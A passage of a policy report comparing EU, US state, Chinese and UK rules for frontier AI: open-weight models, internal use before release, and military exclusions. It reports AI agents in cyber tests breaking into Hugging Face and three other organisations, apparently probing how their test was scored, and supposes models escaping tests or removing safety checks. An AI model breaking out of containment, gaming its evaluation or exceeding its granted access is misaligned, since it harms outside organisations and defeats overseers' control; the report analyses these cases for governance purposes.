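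In the EU, offering the model for download counts as making it available. If its training compute is below 10²⁵ operations and its licence is free and open, DeepSeek doesn't have to write technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Above 10²⁵, DeepSeek loses these exemptions and has the same duties to assess and reduce systemic risk as OpenAI. Its duties therefore depend on whether the model was trained on more than about 34 trillion tokens, or on whether the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk.

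In the US, the model would have to be trained on about 340 trillion tokens to reach the states' threshold, so it is very unlikely to be covered, even though American companies could use it every day. They have good reason to use it, since it costs about $0.87 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable. Several already use other Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi. The state frontier laws don't require a company that only uses a model to test it for catastrophic risks, so if the model's developer is also below the threshold, no one has that duty under these laws.

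The UK has no requirements for the model either, but AISI could test it without asking DeepSeek, because anyone can download the parameters.

Open-weight models create a further problem that no threshold can solve. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and can remove its safeguards through further training. So anything a regulator wants the developer to do has to happen before publication.

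### An American model that Europe does not get

Suppose an American company with $10 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and sells it only in the United States. It might limit sales this way to avoid the EU's duties, or because the US government restricts the model, as it did with Mythos and Fable.

California's law applies in full, and New York's and Illinois's will from their starting dates, while federal testing stays voluntary.

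The EU act does not apply as long as the model stays off the EU market. But if one of the company's customers builds the model into a product and sells it in France, the company remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to the trade publication PPC Land. A contract clause could therefore decide whether the EU's rules bind the company. China's Measures don't apply, because the company offers nothing to the public there. The UK imposes no duties on the company, and AISI would need the company's consent, and possibly the US government's, to test the model.

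None of this protects Europeans from the model. A criminal in Texas could use it to attack a hospital in Lyon, or the model could escape from a test and attack the hospital by itself. The EU's AI Office would have no report on the model, and the developer would not have to tell it about the incident. The developer would have to tell California only if the attack met the state law's definition of a critical incident. That definition doesn't require the harm to happen in California, so a catastrophe in France would count. But the law does not list foreign governments among those with whom officials may share incident reports. New York's law lets its new office share reports more widely, with "other governmental entities".

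According to Uuk's summary, the open letter of November 2026 refers to AI systems that attacked European computer systems after their developers lost control of them. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. It could ask because both companies sell models in Europe. A developer with no business there could more easily ignore the same questions.

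### Who is outside all of these rules?

A developer can legally release a model without doing any work on catastrophic risk under the rules of all four jurisdictions. For example, it could train the model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, publish it for download under an ordinary open licence and offer no service in China. The EU would require a copyright policy and a training summary, but no work on catastrophic risk unless the Commission designated the model. A company outside the four jurisdictions that served only its home market would not have to produce even those two documents, however much compute it used.

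Some other countries are writing their own rules. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of AI regulation worldwide, mentions South Korea's AI Basic Act and proposed laws in Canada and Brazil. But CSIS finds that governments and experts from the Global South were conspicuously absent from the process that produced the main frontier rules.

People in countries without such rules still benefit somewhat from other countries' rules. If the EU makes a developer fix a dangerous flaw, the company will probably ship the corrected model everywhere, since maintaining a less safe version for, say, Kenya would be extra work. But Kenya's government has no right under the EU or US state rules to see the developer's reports, and nobody has to warn it about an incident. It also had no say in how much risk was acceptable.

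### Do a few large markets cover the companies that matter?

There is a good argument that these gaps are small in practice. Only a handful of companies have the money, computing power and staff to build the most advanced models. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Most of these developers want customers in California and Europe. On this view, a rule in one large market can shape what a company does everywhere, because running separate safety programmes would be expensive and awkward.

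Crowell & Moring goes further and reads the three state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, which would mean "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws. The company said the states were beginning to create a de facto national framework.

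The argument holds for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose most capable models are probably trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sold in most large markets. It is weaker for the companies just behind them. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and the gap has been as short as four months. Brundage and colleagues would still count a model seven months behind as a frontier model. If the best American models can do something dangerous today, an open model subject to far fewer legal duties could plausibly do it by next summer.

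A company can also publish the same safety framework worldwide without giving every government the same power to enforce it. OpenAI's framework may apply to a user in Jakarta, but only a few authorities can penalise OpenAI for breaking it. To explain why the rules are similar, CSIS points to the same companies and experts taking part everywhere, and it doubts that the cause is Europe exporting its model. Bengio, for instance, supported California's vetoed bill and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code. Shared advisers can make laws more alike without extending them to developers that have no presence in the jurisdiction.

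### What have governments agreed between them?

China and the United States both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which is still unusual for a statement on frontier risks. The AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026 moved away from the subject, and CSIS finds that international discussions have shifted towards investment, adoption and national sovereignty. The Seoul commitments apply to a company's models wherever it operates, but they are voluntary.

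After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November. If an AI agent from one country attacked systems in the other, a working channel could help officials quickly establish that the attack was an accident. It would not give either country the right to inspect the other's developers, or set a common limit on what developers may build.

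After the US elections in November, the EU renewed its push for a global pact on AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Officials in Brussels had failed to persuade Trump, and they hoped that his weaker position and public anger at technology companies would help. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, because incidents like the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and will probably happen again. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a similar agreement. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the November open letter asked the EU to support it.

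These are still proposals, and the United States and China are the main countries that would have to accept outside checks on their developers. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress but expected it to take time.

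## Do the rules apply before a model is released?

Some laws now apply before a model is released. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues complained that the first rules left out AI systems still in research and development. California and New York have since expressly required large developers to assess the risks of using a model inside the company. The EU AI Act exempts research but imposes some duties that start before release, and lawyers disagree about how far they extend. China's Interim Measures do not apply until a company offers a service to the public. These differences became urgent in summer 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems.

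### What companies do with unreleased models

Developers often use new models internally months before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, according to a company document cited in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have also used more recent models internally before release. Pistillo cites an early 2026 estimate by METR that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

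The internal version of a model can be more dangerous than the one customers get. Companies train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block dangerous answers. For their own research, they often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, according to Kwon and Casper. They may also give an internal model access that no customer would get, such as permission to read private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

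Suppose an employee asks such a model to speed up the company's training software, but words the request carelessly. The model might remove a safety check, and the company could then train its next model without it. A public chatbot that misunderstood the same request could only give a bad answer.

Companies also use their models to build better ones. Google reports that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent based on its Gemini models, made Gemini's training more efficient. OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. Many researchers worry that if AI takes over more of this work, progress could become too fast for people to understand or control. Internal use therefore matters even if every public model is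 safe, because it affects how capable the next public model will be and how soon it arrives.

Users, journalists and independent researchers regularly find faults in public models, but they cannot examine an internal one. An internal model may also be the most valuable one the company has, which gives thieves good reason to look for it. Kwon and Casper point out that strong protection, such as keeping the model on computers with no internet connection, costs money and slows the work down, so a company in a close race may do without it. Authorities in some other industries get involved earlier. US nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their plans for a clinical trial before it begins.

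The table follows one model made by a large developer that sells its models in Europe and the United States. The model is above every compute threshold. New York's duties start on 1 January 2027.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California and New York | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Mostly exempt, but the developer must notify the Commission and deal with risks from development | The safety framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased models from theft | No duties |
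| Use inside the company | Probably covered if the use is in the EU, but disputed | Review of risks before "extensive" use; confidential summaries for the state | No duties |
| Release | All duties | Public transparency report | Filing, for most services open to the public |

### What does the AI Act exempt?

The act has two exemptions for research. Under Article 2(8), it does not apply to research, testing or development before a developer places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) permanently exempts AI that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. The exemptions are meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to *Recital 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

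The permanent exemption covers only models and systems built "specifically" for scientific research, and research must be their "sole purpose". A general model that helps with experiments and also writes the company's software does not qualify. The act does not define scientific research or "product-oriented" research, but its preamble distinguishes between them, and product-oriented research is exempt only until the resulting system goes into use.

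Pistillo explains the difference by comparison with REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, researchers who train a small model to deceive people in order to study deception would be doing scientific research. A company that used AI to improve the training of its next commercial model would be doing product research.

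Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits. Research can be very large without being product development, as the Large Hadron Collider is. The EU's data protection law counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific research, which would favour AI companies. A discovery from curiosity-driven research can also become the basis of a commercial model a year later.

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an early page of questions and answers, some duties apply before release despite Article 2(8), because they cover the development of models that a company intends to release. One is the Article 52 duty to notify the Commission about a model above the compute threshold. Developers usually know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold, because they have to reserve the computing power in advance. Article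 55 then requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model. The Commission therefore expects discussions with developers to start early.

A company that never planned to release a model could argue that these duties don't apply to it. Whether it would be right depends on how the act treats internal use.

### Does internal use count under the AI Act?

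The argument that the EU AI Act applies before a model is released depends on the difference between a model and a system. A system is one or more models plus the software that lets people use them or lets the models act, such as a coding agent. Under Article 3(11), a developer puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a customer for first use or "for own use in the Union". If a company gives its engineers in Paris a coding agent that no outsider can use, it has arguably put a system into service.

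But the duties on the most capable AI apply to models, and Article 2(1) covers a developer of general-purpose models only when it places them on the market. Under Recital 97, also in the preamble, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. Most useful internal models would meet this condition, because a model needs tools and access before it can do much work.

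Recital 97 also makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission concludes that the exception does not apply to those models. On this view, a small firm can use its own modest model to sort invoices without taking on a model developer's duties, but OpenAI cannot avoid those duties by keeping its most capable model in-house. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also list using a model for "internal processes" as one way of placing it on the market.

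There are good arguments against this reading. In ordinary language, a company that keeps a product to itself has not placed it on the market. If internal business use counted, there would be little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, yet the drafters used both terms. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The argument for coverage also depends heavily on a recital, which EU courts use to interpret a law's articles but not to override them.

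Pistillo answers that excluding internal models would be strange, because the act would then cover a company's internal use of a simple, specialised AI system but not of its most capable general model. He thinks the provisions fit together best if the act covers internal use and exempts only scientific research and work before any deployment, though he calls the question open. His reading seems better for models with systemic risk. The drafters wrote an exception for internal use and then immediately added that these models should always be covered. "Always" would make little sense there if internal use fell outside the act anyway.

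Article 3(11) refers to use "in the Union", so a company that let only its staff in San Francisco use a model might be outside the act. But other parts of Article 2 cover people in the EU who use a system built elsewhere, and foreign companies if their system's output is used in the EU. The act could therefore apply if an internal system in California designed experiments that colleagues in Dublin carried out. A company could avoid this uncertainty by keeping its European staff away from both the system and its results.

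### What counts as "extensive" use in California and New York?

The two state laws cover internal use more clearly. Both define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases the model. But large developers' safety frameworks must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. These developers must also review their assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

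The developer also sends the state a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every quarter. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. A developer that reports a critical incident must say whether it involved internal use.

Neither law defines "extensively". One company might let 20 researchers use a new model for three months, while another runs 5,000 copies without supervision for a weekend. The first company's use lasts longer, but the second may get more work out of its model and take a greater risk. Kwon and Casper note that legislators did not say whether to judge by duration, volume, how closely the model is connected to other systems, or how much the company relies on it. The developer therefore decides first, and it has a reason to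 conclude that its use is not yet extensive. New York's office may be able to define the word there by regulation.

China's Interim Measures impose no comparable duty, since they exempt organisations that offer no service to the public. A Chinese company could spend years using an unregistered model to write its own software. Chinese officials have since proposed ethics reviews and development standards that would apply more broadly.

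### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU act and its Code of Practice with the two state laws and a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three common gaps: the scope is unclear, the checkpoints are fixed even though the systems keep changing, and regulators lack information.

The scope of the Senate bill, for example, is unclear. It would require anyone who develops advanced AI for use in commerce to take part in government evaluations, but the ban that enforces this duty applies only to "deploying" a system, which means releasing it outside the company. A developer that used a powerful model only to automate its own research could refuse to take part and carry on, because there would be no release for the government to block. The line between research and use is also hard to draw in principle. A company that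 uses an AI system to speed up work on its successor may call this research, but it also relies on the system every day.

Checkpoints work best for products that stay the same between releases. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January. Throughout February, it trains the model a little more each day on its own code, connects it to new tools and gives it new tasks. By March, the model can do far more than in January, though no single change looked important. The state laws let the company define which changes are large enough to require new disclosures. The EU's Code requires an update when the developer has reason to think its earlier safety case no longer holds. This test is closer to what matters, but it also relies on the developer's judgement.

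Regulators' lack of information may be the hardest gap to close. They can demand documents only if they know which company to ask and what it might have, which is hard to tell when a model is used only internally. New York's register will list large developers, but not the models they use internally. In the EU, a signatory of the Code sends the AI Office its safety framework, but has to submit the detailed model report only when it places the model on the market. Unless internal use counts as placing on the market, officials could read how a company generally manages risk without seeing any test results for its most capable model.

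State officials have a similar problem with the quarterly summaries, because the laws do not require developers to include the underlying results. An employee who speaks out may be the only independent source of information. Of the two laws, only California's protects any employees from retaliation.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

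On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, the earliest in April. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one for internal use only, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* explains that a testing partner had set up the environment wrongly, so the model had real internet access when it should have been in a simulation.

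California's SB 53 was already in force, but it defines critical incidents so narrowly that the companies may not have had to report the break-ins. The confidential summaries might have included more, but it's unclear whether testing a model counts as using it internally. If it doesn't, a company could run a large and dangerous test without mentioning it in any summary.

Article 2(8) of the EU act exempts "testing" before release, which could cover both companies but perhaps not every incident. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 by June. If the model was already available in Europe when it broke into an organisation, Anthropic would find it hard to rely on the exemption, even though it was running a test at the time.

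Both companies have also signed the Code of Practice, which covers a model's whole life, including development. For OpenAI, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have started around 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A developer that monitors its tests poorly gets more time to report, because the deadline starts only when it finds out what its agents have done.

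If DeepSeek had run a similar test in China, the Interim Measures would not have applied, because the company would not have been offering a service. China's general cybersecurity rules might have applied.

### The European Commission's inquiry

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen met the act's Scientific Panel on 9 October 2026. According to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, she mentioned incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations had attacked companies as well as European, Australian and American websites.

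Euronews reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had asked for more information because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, what effects they had in the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since.

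Some lawyers argued that the act applies only to models already on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute how far the act reaches. An official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules while a model was being tested, but would apply them if the model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official believed had happened with Hugging Face.

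The official's approach is hard to find in the text of the act, though it sounds reasonable. A developer places a model on the market by supplying it to others or, on the broader reading, by using it in its own business. A model's escape from a test is neither. The approach would also apply the rules too late. Developers need to assess the risks of a test before they run it, but the act would not require this until the model had already escaped.

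The Commission has a stronger argument under Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic both develop models for the European market, so they have to address the systemic risks that arise from development. A model that attacks strangers during a test is a clear example of such a risk. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the act's exemptions. The argument would be weaker for a model that the company never intended to release, such as the internal one involved in Anthropic's tests.

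KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January 2027. The proceedings had not begun when the article appeared. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

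A formal case could worsen relations with Donald Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. For other developers, the most important result would be a decision on where the research exemption ends. If the Commission won under Article 55, any company that develops its most capable models for the EU market would be legally required to secure its tests. If the Commission lost, the EU would probably have to amend the act to impose that requirement.

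### How much protection does research need?

Researchers sometimes have to build dangerous models to make other models safer. Some have trained a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, to see whether ordinary safety training would remove it. Others have given a model a secret goal and asked auditors to find it. If each experiment required the same risk assessment as a commercial release, a team would run fewer of them, and a university might not run any.

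Even the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face had a useful purpose, because developers and governments need to know how well a model can hack. A law that made such tests slow or legally risky could leave everyone less informed about the danger. Companies also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because a detailed report on an unreleased model would be valuable to competitors and could leak from a government office. Kwon and Casper, who want more oversight of internal models, accept that badly written rules could discourage useful experiments.

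These arguments are good reasons to protect experiments, but they don't justify exempting a company that uses a powerful model every day to write its software. They also depend on the assumption that an experiment harms nobody outside the laboratory. The EU's chemicals law gives scientific research more freedom only if researchers control people's exposure to the substance. Lawmakers could similarly exempt an AI test only if the developer had taken adequate measures to contain the model. Most academic work on small models would still be exempt, but a test of hacking agents that could reach the internet would not.

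Kwon and Casper suggest that duties for internal use could depend on what a system does rather than on whether the company calls the work research. An internal model might need a full risk assessment once the company relied on it for important work, connected it to sensitive systems or ran it with reduced safeguards. Regulators would find this hard to check because they would have to rely on what the company told them. It would be easier to check whether a company had used a set amount of computing power to run a model, but duties based on that threshold could apply to a harmless model that is used heavily and miss a dangerous one that is run only briefly.

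## Why are military systems left out, and what governs them instead?

In 2024 Bengio and colleagues also criticized the first rules for leaving out military AI. Little has changed since. The EU AI Act expressly excludes military systems, China's Interim Measures don't mention them, and California's law makes exceptions for the federal government. The law of armed conflict and the armed forces' own policies apply instead, but few outsiders can check whether the forces comply. When the US military and a frontier developer went to court in 2026 over limits on the use of a model, the limits came from the developer's terms of use, not an AI law.

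### What the EU excludes, and why

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems that people sell, deploy or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether or not they have modified them. The exclusion depends on purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as soldiers.

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. The act's preamble relies on that article, and Recital 24 also justifies the exclusion for defence on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI that helps to use lethal force.

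EU law limits what governments can call national security. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) cite the EU's Court of Justice, which defines the term as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for instance against terrorism. Road safety and the running of the courts don't qualify. The court has also held that a national security purpose does not by itself exempt a government from EU law. A legal blog post, *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that the act's exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could bring the act into line with it.

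The civil society group ECNL (2022) found it unclear whether an early draft covered systems that companies built for armies on their own initiative, and whether peacekeeping counted as military. The final wording resolves the first question by excluding any system marketed only for military purposes, whoever built it. It is still unclear whether peacekeeping counts as military, although the preamble treats humanitarian work as civilian.

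### One model, civilian and military customers

Suppose a French company trains a model above the EU's compute threshold and sells access to hospitals and to the defence ministry. The company keeps all its developer duties, including those on systemic risk, because the model is on the civilian market.

The answer is less clear if the ministry is the only customer, and no court has decided it. Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" and does not mention models, whereas the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6) mentions both. On a literal reading, the company would still have a model developer's duties. A government could reply that Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security, and that inspecting an army's model would interfere with those powers.

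Suppose the company uses its model to build a system that searches live video for a particular face. The table shows how the Commission's guidelines and the preamble apply to different uses of that system.

| Sale or use of the system | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells it only to the army | No |
| The company sells it to the army and the police | Yes, and the company must make it comply |
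| The army buys a civilian version to guard a base | Not to the army's use |
| An intelligence agency hires a private firm to run it | Not to that use |
| The police borrow the army's version | Yes, and the police must check that it complies before they use it |
| Frontex, the EU's border agency, uses it | Yes |

The act also bans the police from using real-time face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding certain victims, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in certain serious crimes, so they could not use the army's system to scan a demonstration for people with unpaid fines. They might also struggle to check whether the system complied, because the company had no duty under the act to write the documentation they would need.

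Terrorism makes the boundary harder to draw. The court counts it as a matter of national security, but the act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security. An intelligence service looking for a bomber's face could be exempt while police looking for the same man would not be. Human rights groups worried that police would use the exemption to get around the bans, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act*. The European Commission's guidelines say that the act always covers police work, which should ease that worry, but they are not binding.

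### Express exceptions and silence elsewhere

Biden's 2023 executive order left the government's own military and intelligence AI systems to a separate national security memorandum, which section 4.8 called for and Biden signed in October 2024. The order's reporting duty for companies, however, made no exception for military customers. A framework issued with the memorandum prohibited some uses, such as removing people from the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump's revocation of the order did not in itself cancel the memorandum.

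California's SB 53 has no general military exclusion, but two of its clauses limit what the state can ask about military work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". If a lawful US Air Force strike planned with a model's help killed 60 people, the developer would not have to report the deaths as a catastrophic risk that had materialised. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a contract forbade a company to reveal how well its model jams enemy radar, for example, the company could omit that from its public risk summary, but the rest of the law would still apply.

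China's Interim Measures don't mention the armed forces. They apply only to services for the public, so they don't cover a company that supplies a model only to the People's Liberation Army. Chinese legislators do sometimes write express exceptions. The Data Security Law of 2021, for instance, leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

The UK has no frontier AI law, so it has no military exclusion. The Ministry of Defence published its own AI policy in June 2022, nine months before the white paper for civilian regulators.

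Military systems are harder to bring under a law that expressly excludes them than under one that doesn't mention them. If China's planned AI law covers a system's whole life, it could reach military development unless the drafters write an exception. The EU would have to amend the AI Act to cover military systems, and member states would probably object that the treaties leave national security to them.

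### The law of armed conflict and the armed forces' own policies

The law of armed conflict binds the armed forces of all four jurisdictions. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions. If a model identifies a lorry in drone footage as a missile launcher, the commander must still do what is feasible to make sure it isn't a farmer's lorry.

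These rules apply only in armed conflict and govern attacks, whatever software the attacker uses. They don't require a developer to test a model, protect its parameters or report its escape. Courts may apply ordinary civil law, for example on liability, to military AI outside operations, as Cheverton (2025) points out in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.

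States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful. China, the UK and every EU member have joined. The United States has not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. None of them has to publish the results.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires realistic testing and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban these weapons. Senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before use in the field, though the department can waive this review when the military need is urgent. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or a language model that summarises intelligence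 reports, although a bad summary could also lead to a strike on the wrong building. Because the directive is an internal instruction, the department can change it without Congress.

Britain's 2022 policy sets five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". In November 2024 it turned the principles into more detailed instructions for its staff, JSP 936. Like the American directive, the British rules are stricter about human control than any of the civilian frontier laws, but they contain no duty to an outside regulator.

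Governments have also signed international declarations on military AI, none of them binding.

| Declaration | United States | China | UK | EU member states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many |
| Political Declaration on responsible military use, launched by the US in 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Most |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Many |
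| Declaration of the A Coruña summit, February 2026 | No | No | Yes | Some, including France and Germany |

The two governments with the most advanced AI have thus moved away from these texts, while others have continued to sign them. But Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is short and covers only one kind of decision, but it is the one where a mistake would do the most harm.

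### Who can inspect military AI?

The armed forces mostly oversee their own use of AI. In the United States, the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional committees can also investigate, often in secret. In Britain, Parliament's Defence Committee can question ministers but depends on what they choose to disclose. The EU's AI Office has no authority over an army's use of AI. China's military answers to the Communist Party, and no independent body publishes reviews of its systems.

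Journalists can sometimes find out more. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records of the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that its publisher, The Intercept, had to sue to obtain. Suing is a slow way to learn what a government has bought, and it does not show whether the product is safe.

Checking another country's systems is harder still. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with nuclear weapons. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI models. Researchers can partly trace how a model reaches its answers, but Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government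 laboratory, find these methods too immature to give evidence that experts everywhere would accept. An inspector could not tell from a model's parameters whether an army used it to plan deliveries or air strikes.

Rival governments can also use confidence-building measures, a less ambitious option in which they share information to reduce mistrust without agreeing to any limits. These measures are easier to negotiate, but a government can share only what it wants others to see.

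### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A contract can limit how an army uses a model even if no AI law does. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out over such limits.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the history Anthropic gave in a court petition. The department began using the company's Claude model in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The restriction on autonomous warfare was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons after a review.

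In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove these limits too, and it refused. By then the military was using Claude in classified systems, reportedly including the January operation in which US forces captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. On 4 March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This stopped defence contractors from using the company's products in their work for the department.

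Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. She found that the government wanted to make a "public example" of the company for its criticism and had no stated basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) and Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one.

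ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law meant.

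The department's worry is reasonable, because a commander cannot rely on software that may refuse a task mid-operation because its maker disapproves. This is a good reason to buy another model, but a weaker one for barring contractors from using Claude in any of their work for the department, since a firm that used it to check invoices would put no operation at risk.

The ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, but the company has estimated its lost business at billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was fast-tracking its switch to other suppliers.

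On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

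OpenAI says that its defence contracts contain similar limits. Under principles it published in July 2026, the contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This does not make clear why Anthropic's limits led to a blacklisting and OpenAI's did not. The wording may differ, or the department may object to Anthropic's power to enforce its limits through the model.

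Contract terms partly substituted for a law, but only until the department changed supplier. Congress has not decided whether the military may use frontier models for autonomous killing or mass surveillance, so the limits depend on what each company will accept and how much the department needs its model. OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses and says that companies should not make these decisions alone. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to report incidents to the department.

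### Should the military be exempt?

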